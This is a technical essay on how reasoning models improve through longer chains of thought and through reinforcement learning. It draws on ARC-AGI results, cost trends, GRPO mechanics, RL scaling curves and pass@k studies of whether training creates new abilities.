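| Tokens written ÷ tokens in pre-training | Extra thinking the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (little use) | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | about 16 times |

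Extra thinking beat the larger model on the easy problems, and on most of the medium ones unless the model was heavily used. On the hardest problems, it barely helped and the larger model did better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pre-training, because the team increased the model's size without training it on more data, which the Chinchilla experiments had shown to be an inefficient use of compute. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of repeated attempts, since more attempts or revisions help little if a model almost never finds the right approach.

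### From o3 to teams of agents on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that test whether a system can work out the rule behind a puzzle it has never seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The series became famous in December 2024 through OpenAI's o3. Earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on 100 puzzles that were not public:

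| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 |

The chains of thought averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so OpenAI used the extra compute only to make more attempts. About 172 times the compute improved the odds of a right answer by a factor of 2.2. On the same benchmark, according to Ord, OpenAI's models typically go from 20% to 80% with 100 times more tokens, which improves the odds by a factor of 16. The comparison is rough because the runs start from different scores, but it agrees with the AIME results. As long as longer chains still help, they improve the odds much more than additional attempts do for the same compute.

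The o3 result was slightly weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, because OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

ARC Prize made the second version, ARC-AGI-2, harder for machines but not for people. Each puzzle in it was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams had passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

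Several copies of an open model, compressed to fit on cheap hardware, can now do this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. The system uses agents, which means that software runs the model in a loop where it takes an action, such as running a program, sees the result and decides what to do next. Each agent separately writes and tests programs that might perform the change in the puzzle. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The method suits these puzzles because the agents can partially check their work by rejecting any program that fails on the examples.

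Longer jobs need memory as well as checks, because an agent without memory keeps rediscovering the same things. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs to files, which they reread when they run out of room for the full history.

The effect of memory can be very large. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described two changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. That September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar comparison with a stronger model. At its maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software,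 which keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward, and 98.6% with its earlier reasoning preserved. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with its reasoning preserved. So ARC-AGI-3 also leaves little room for improvement, at least for models that keep their earlier reasoning.

Adding more agents also has limits. Niu and colleagues conclude that teams gain from having agents with different information, tools or kinds of mistake, not from numbers alone. In one experiment they describe, performance levelled off as the network of agents grew. If all the agents are copies of one model and share a blind spot, they can confidently agree on the wrong answer, whether they debate or vote.

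### How much of the gain comes from length

Reasoning models have had extra training and also write much more, so it isn't obvious which of the two explains their better scores. Ord tries to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, usually called Claude Sonnet 3.6, which he takes to be the model Anthropic started from.

He plots the newer model's scores at different output lengths, draws a line through them, and measures how far below the line the older model falls. That gap is what training adds when both models write the same amount. The rest of the improvement comes from chains of thought up to about 30 times longer. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, he attributes 6 points to training at equal length and 28 points to the longer chains. The figures are 9 and 15 on PhD-level science questions, and 4 and 45 on a practice version of the AIME.

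Ord attributes much less of the gain to training than Ho and Berg, who found a roughly equal split with the same data, because Ord corrects for the extra text that the newer model writes even with its thinking switched off. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, that would make the effect of training look bigger than it is, so it doesn't matter much to this conclusion.

But the longer chains may have been useful only because of the training. Ordinary models gain much less from extra text, as DeepSeek found when it took a majority vote over GPT-4o's answers. Snell and colleagues had to train their models before they could revise their own answers usefully. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

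Ord largely accepts this and says the training unlocked the longer chains. But then his figures can't be shares of the credit, because the 28 points depend on both the training and the long chains. Most of them disappear without the training, and all 28 disappear if the trained model isn't allowed to produce long chains. Ord's comparison does show that most of the improvement is available only to someone who pays for the longer answer.

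### Whether the expense lasts

Ord sees the cost of this extra thinking as the main problem. He estimates that the first round of reasoning training raised the cost of training a model by about 1%. But if the best results take 30 times as many tokens, they cost 30 times as much to deliver, and AI companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them. Thinking for longer also doesn't change the model, so the next person who asks the same question has to pay for the same thinking again.

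Epoch AI agrees that the cost comes with every use, but doubts that it will stay high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Chips get cheaper, and engineers find ways to run models more efficiently. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's successful chains of thought, which turns some of the recurring expense into a one-time expense. And models learn to reach the same answer in fewer words.

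Its main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

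To test the two arguments, suppose a law firm has a model check 100,000 contracts a year. A quick check costs 10 cents per contract, or $10,000 in the first year. A thorough check, with 30 times as much thinking, costs $3 per contract, or $300,000. A second firm starts with the same thorough check but wants a harder one every year, which would have cost ten times as much as the previous year's check if run on the previous year's models.

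| Year | Same check, costs fall 5 times a year | Same check, costs fall 10 times a year | Harder check each year, costs fall 5 times | Harder check each year, costs fall 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |

Epoch AI is right about the first firm. Even at the slower rate, its yearly bills would total only $375,000 if they continued forever. That is a quarter more than the first year's bill, so the recurring cost is almost a one-off payment. Ord is right about the second firm, whose bill never falls and, at the slower rate, doubles every year. An AI company that competes to have the best model is in the second firm's position, while most of its customers are probably closer to the first.

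The example makes two assumptions that favor Epoch AI. The first is that the firm doesn't check more contracts as the price drops, though many firms would. The second is that costs keep falling fast. Epoch AI itself warns that models below a certain size may be unable to do demanding work, however well they are trained. It adds that small models trained on the output of large ones tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which would make costs seem to fall faster than they do.

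More thinking can also make a task cost less. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the full test cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and the test cost $26,098. The model thought more about each move and so needed fewer moves, which saved more money than the extra thinking cost. The same is probably true of other long tasks in which a careless step wastes hours of work, but not of a single exam question.

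Whether a cost is too high also depends on the price of the alternative. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle, while the two runs of o3 cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. If costs fall fivefold a year, the cheaper run would match the human price in about a year and the more expensive one in a little over four.

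## What a model gains from more reinforcement learning

Unlike longer thinking, reinforcement learning improves the model itself, so every later answer benefits. Outsiders can't easily measure how large that benefit is, because the leading companies have published few numbers on it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments on small models.

### One training step

R1-Zero was trained with **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), the starting point for most open research on reasoning models. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so it needs no separate estimate of how hard the problem is.

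Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when you divide $7^{100}$ by 5, and the model makes four attempts. One ends with the right answer, 1, and the others end with 2, 2 and 4, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failed attempt gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

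The training program then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, the program tries to raise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps $\rho$ within a narrow range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, that range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token in the successful attempt starts at $\rho = 1$, which gives a value of 1.73. If its probability rises from 10% to 12%, the value rises to 2.08 and then stops rising, so the program has no reason to push further. In a failed attempt, the program stops pushing a 10% token down once it reaches 8%. The model then makes new attempts and the limits start afresh. Without them, a few lucky attempts could change the model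 too much.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the program has no way to determine which tokens led to the reward. If a successful attempt includes a page of unproductive reasoning before the right approach, training reinforces that page too, and only averaging over many attempts corrects this. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pre-training does.

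If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, four attempts will all fail 96% of the time, and 16 attempts 85% of the time. For a problem that it solves 95% of the time, 16 attempts will all succeed 44% of the time. So problems stop being useful as the model masters them. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left out problems whose attempts had all earned the same reward, and when they stopped using any problem that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time.

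More attempts per problem make an uninformative group less likely, but they leave less compute for other problems and for further steps. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the best compromise with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget, then levelled off. On fairly easy problems it levelled off at 512, and going up to 2,048 didn't help. Extra attempts on easy problems made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while on hard problems they turned up rare successes for it to learn from.

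A large run in 2026 works in much the same way, but at a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training a model with about a trillion parameters. Each training step uses 1,568 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. The average attempt is more than 100,000 tokens long because the tasks include long programming jobs. Generating the attempts took 44% of the compute, and updating the model took another 44%. The remaining 12% went to grading, because Xiaomi also uses AI graders to compare solutions to the same problem. This lets a good program score higher than a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

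### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to find out how the gains from such steps add up. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and kept 1,000 of the problems aside for testing. After the first stretch of training, the share of test problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

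$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the score after an amount $C$ of compute, and $R_0$ is the starting score. $A$ now stands for the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises.

The table gives scores for a made-up model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway between the two after 1,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$. The last column extends a straight line through the first three scores.

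| GPU-hours | Score on the curve | Points gained from the last tenfold increase | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | – | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 | 72.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0% | 0.4 | 89.1% |

A developer who measured the model at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours would see the same gain from each tenfold increase and might expect the next one to raise the score to 73%. The model would score less than 60%. More frequent measurements would help only a little, because between those three measurements the curve stays within about two percentage points of a straight line, a difference that ordinary noise could hide.

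The team tested its formula by predicting the result of a long run before it was over. It fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest part, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 65%. A power law of the kind people use for pre-training, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 100%.

This was a real prediction and a good one, but it covered only one doubling of compute. A second test, on a much larger model, extended the curve by a factor of 2.8. Kaplan and colleagues' pre-training law held over eight tenfold increases, so these experiments don't show that reinforcement learning is equally predictable.

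The most useful finding for developers was that different training recipes have different ceilings. For example, because of rounding, the software that writes the attempts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the team had both use more precise numbers in the last layer of the network, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some choices that raise the ceiling also slow early progress. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 made it learn more slowly at first but do better in the end, as did training on more problems per step. A company that picks its recipe from short trials could easily choose one with a lower ceiling.

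It's less clear how much any single choice matters. The team combined its best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time, and most of the versions had nearly the same ceiling. With the other choices in place, the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

The ceiling also depends on the model and the problems. The larger model overtook the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning, and its ceiling was much higher. So when performance levels off in one run, that recipe has reached its limit for that model and those problems, but a developer can still change any of the three.

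### Straight lines

Some companies describe their progress with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a reasoning model, reports "log-linear growth" of this kind as the number of training steps increased, both in the share of problems the model solved in one attempt and in the share it solved at least once in 16. Meta measured this growth on the training problems. It also reports that accuracy on new problems rose smoothly, which is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

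A straight line has to bend before it reaches 100%, but it can be a good description of the middle of an S-shaped curve. On a logarithmic axis the curve is steepest at $C_{\text{mid}}$, where each tenfold increase in compute adds points at a rate of

$$\frac{\ln 10}{4}\,B\,(A - R_0) \approx 0.58\,B\,(A - R_0)$$

For the made-up model above, that is about 23 points. The slope decreases slowly on either side, so the two laws are nearly impossible to tell apart over a short range and differ only in what they predict after it.

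*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Berkeley, tested which law predicts better. The group trained two copies of an open 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice the amount used for the fit.

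Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. A company that saw only the first 200 steps would have had no good way of knowing which pattern to expect.

Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. On tests of programming and planning, the scores fluctuated more and often departed from the predicted curve. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the estimated ceiling depended heavily on how the group measured compute. The mixed run had reached 36.7% by step 200. The S-shaped curve had a ceiling of 48.5% when the group measured compute in GPU-hours but 38.0% when it counted training steps, so the model had either about 12 points left to gain or about one. On the 2024 AIME, the two estimates differed by less than a point.

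Khatri and colleagues tested their models mainly on problems from the same collection they trained on, which probably made their curves neater. Most users of reasoning models care about other tasks, where predictions have a much weaker track record.

Xiaomi's run is evidence that the gains continue at a larger scale, at least for a while. Its largest model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark for agents, over a run that cost $2.6 million. A smaller version improved from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. *MiMo-V2.6* shows both scores rising steadily with spending. But progress also looks steady in the middle of an S-shaped curve, so we can't infer from one run how much another tenfold increase in spending would raise the scores.

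### What the base model contributes

The experiments so far held the base model fixed, or compared just a few. Learning how pre-training affects the returns from reinforcement learning requires training many base models, which is too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

The researchers pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in games between people. Then they trained the models on examples of reasoning, written entirely in chess moves, that explored several ways a game might continue. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. This follows the usual order of training for a reasoning model at a tiny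 fraction of the cost.

The group ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Its runs were too short to reach a ceiling, so it used the straight-line law and related both the height and the slope of each line to the pre-training:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of tokens in pre-training and $C$ the compute for reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, so $f(L)$ is the score that a model with loss $L$ reaches after that much reinforcement learning.

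Models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. After a lot of reinforcement learning, ranking the models by prediction loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score (a correlation of −0.99, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score). The loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores before any reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

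For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. With a small budget, the model was so weak that reinforcement learning taught it little, and more pre-training was more useful. As the budget grew, extra pre-training helped less and reinforcement learning helped more. If the budget grew 100-fold while the best share rose from 5% to 32%, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 640-fold and compute for pre-training 72-fold, though pre-training would still use most of the total.

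These results measure how often a model solves a puzzle in one attempt, not whether reinforcement learning also widens the range of problems it can solve at all. Chess is also an unusually simple subject, with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematical text and saved at 14 points during training. The later versions again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one subject and one model, which is very small by the standards of 2026.

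If the pattern holds for large models, the two kinds of training support each other more than they compete. The ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' experiments would also be less alarming, since a better base model would raise the ceiling and let the same reinforcement learning improve the model further.

A developer with more compute for reinforcement learning must also decide how large to make the model. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) by training small networks from scratch on two video games. The best network size grew roughly as $C^{0.44}$ in Starpilot, a shooter, and as $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax, a survival game, where $C$ is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the network about 2.7 times larger and give it about 3.7 times as much practice. This is close to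 the rule for pre-training, where size and data should grow at the same rate.

The formulas predicted the best network size for a tenfold larger budget to within 3% in Craftax and 31% in Starpilot. But over one range of budgets in Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one and then fell behind again. The group thinks this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies, then dropped that skill as they learned to earn more reward by entering a dungeon, which didn't require fighting. Replacing a skill takes less capacity than adding one, so the larger network lost its advantage for a while.

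The choice of measure mattered too. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute when the group used Elo ratings, which depend only on which network scores higher in the same game, but the predictions were poor with the games' own scores. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every task. Their networks had no pre-training and used no language, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to reasoning models, but the warning about rewards probably does. A company that trains a model on many kinds of task at once gives it many chances to improve at one skill while getting worse at another.

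### Is more training a worse deal than more thinking?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales far worse than inference. His main evidence is a pair of charts OpenAI published with o1. In these charts, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord reasons that it needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would then take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

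He supports this with a chart from the launch of o3 that shows o1 and then o3 over the course of training. On another version of the AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. That range of compute is much wider than the one Khatri and colleagues covered, and the gains continued beyond o1.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded, and the charts give somewhat different answers. On the o1 chart, 100 times the compute raised the score by 33 points, or 16.5 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases, which is about 4,300 times the compute. You can instead assume that each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor.

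| Chart | Reading | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80%, on a straight line | The same, with steady improvement in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% for 100 times the compute | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% for 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

Small errors in reading the charts also change the result a lot. If each end of the o1 line is off by two points, the straight-line answer could be anywhere from about 1,800 to 14,000. Ord's number has the right order of magnitude for these models, but it is a rough estimate, and most of the readings fall below it.

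Ord also compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens, which fits his rule that ten times the training has about the same effect as three times the thinking. He finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, and suggests that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But that increase is his guess, and GPT-5 could need fewer tokens for other reasons, so the second comparison adds little support for the rule.

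Epoch AI accepts that more thinking often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because the slopes come from a small number of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. OpenAI later released a version of the o1 charts that gives the relative amounts of compute, and they match what Ord had assumed, which partly answers the objection about the axis. The other objections still stand, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one company and one mathematics contest.

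Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as plain GRPO. If OpenAI's methods have improved by as much since o1, reinforcement learning would now be about as steep as inference was on the original charts, and 100 times the training would be enough for the whole rise from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI thinks substantial progress is likely, partly because OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the company's costs. It admits that Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, so the same improvement may not be possible at OpenAI's scale. A steeper curve can also level off sooner.

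The chess experiments suggest another reason the slope may have changed. OpenAI has improved its base models since it trained o1 and o3. If better pre-training makes reinforcement learning more productive in large models too, Ord's charts underestimate how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now improves a model. No company has published the curves that would settle this.

Even at half the slope, reinforcement learning could be a better purchase than longer answers. Ord gives the example of a company that spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Raising that to 10% increases the total cost of training by about 9%. By his rule, getting the same improvement from longer answers would take about three times as many tokens in every answer. The extra training is an excellent bargain for a company with many users, but it becomes less of one as reinforcement learning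 grows into a large part of the training bill.

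## Whether the training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning for two reasons. The model may have gained a **new ability**, so that it now solves problems it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. Or the training may have made the model reliably use an ability it already had, which is called **elicitation**. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, it might stop helping once it has brought out all the useful ones.

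### Counting attempts

A model that goes from 10% to 50% on a test could have done so in either way. To find out which, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compute **pass@k**, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If there are $n$ problems, and the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the expected value is

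$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

When $k$ is 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. When $k$ is large, a problem counts as solved even if the model rarely solves it, so pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all. If training created new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

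Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, the model always solves one and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as accurate on a first attempt, and most users would prefer it. But the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and almost always solves both problems with fifty, so training has made the model worse when it is allowed many attempts.

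### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that training brings out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The group found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures.

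The researchers also trained models themselves, using 2,000 mathematics problems. First-attempt accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Lucky guesses can distort such comparisons. Every answer on the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 they checked. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

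Two small experiments also suggest that the training brings out existing abilities. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from this kind of training, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is not very surprising, because it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not far beyond its reach.

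Training can widen the range of problems a small model can solve if the model learns from a better one. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and it solved many more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. The limit they found was therefore shown only for models that learn from their own attempts, and only at the scale of the runs they tested.

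### Longer runs and longer tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a project called ProRL. They continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported that the model could solve a wider range of problems. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Berkeley group that compared scaling curves, the gains were largest on tasks where the base model had solved few problems even with many attempts.

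Companies report something similar from larger runs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* from Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that reinforcement learning improved both the average attempt and the best of several, and suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Meta says that the rise in Muse Spark's pass@16 shows that the model became more reliable without losing diversity. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the question. In one of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, on 500 mathematics problems, the trained model was still slightly ahead at 64 attempts but had fallen behind by 256.

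Yue and colleagues thought tasks with many rounds of interaction might give a different result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this on agents that wrote programs with feedback, used software tools, queried databases and crossed a frozen lake in a simple game. This time the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

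To find out why, the group put a base model and its trained version in the same situation partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model acted better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base model. Training had mostly made the model better at recovering from mistakes. With a tight limit on turns, its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared.

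Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's individual actions, but it would rarely take enough of them in a row. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that takes the right step 80% of the time will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that 80% to 98%, the model will finish 36% of the time. It could already take every step, but only after training can it do the task in practice.

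The group estimated that the trained agent's successful runs were typically about $10^{99}$ times more likely under the trained model than under the base model. That figure is too large to take literally as a measure of this effect, because it compares the probabilities of a run's exact wording, and the same solution can be worded in countless ways. Even successful runs produced by the base model were about 200 billion times more likely under the trained model.

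Developers can also try to widen a model's reach on purpose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's reach, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Part of the gain is due to the teacher's guidance, since learning from a teacher's solutions also widened a model's reach in Yue and colleagues' tests.

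### What changes in the solutions

Cheng and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained Qwen model and its base model 1,024 attempts each at every problem in six benchmarks. They found that training widened the range of problems the model could solve in some cases and narrowed it in others.

| Benchmark | One attempt, before → after | 1,024 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
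| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Most of the changes in the last column mean little. Each AIME has 30 problems, and each year's result changed because of just two. The base model had solved one of the problems that the trained model "lost" only once in 1,024 attempts. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice with four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

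The BoxNet result is much stronger. BoxNet's puzzles involve moving boxes to their targets, and the model solved 51 of 100 instead of 34, although it had trained only on mathematics. A version that also trained on programming problems solved 67. On one puzzle, a Gemma model from Google failed in all 1,024 attempts before training, so its success rate was almost certainly below 0.3%. After training, it succeeded in 749.

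The programming results include a real case of each half of the two-problem example. One task asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, often enough to be useful. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On another task, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74.

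Solving more problems within many attempts doesn't prove that the model learned something new. If training raises the success rate on a puzzle from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues studied a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can rise or fall without the model gaining or losing any strategies, because training can change how often the model picks each one.

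They therefore compared the methods the two models used. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and used another AI model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained one. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question.

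The 12.7% figure probably overstates the novelty, because a method that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being missing from a sample of 16. In one example, the task was to find places in a text where two patterns occur close together. All 16 base answers compared every pair of places, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster standard technique. The base model could already use binary search, and did so in half of its answers to another question. Training taught it to use the technique on this problem too, which is useful but well short of inventing a technique.

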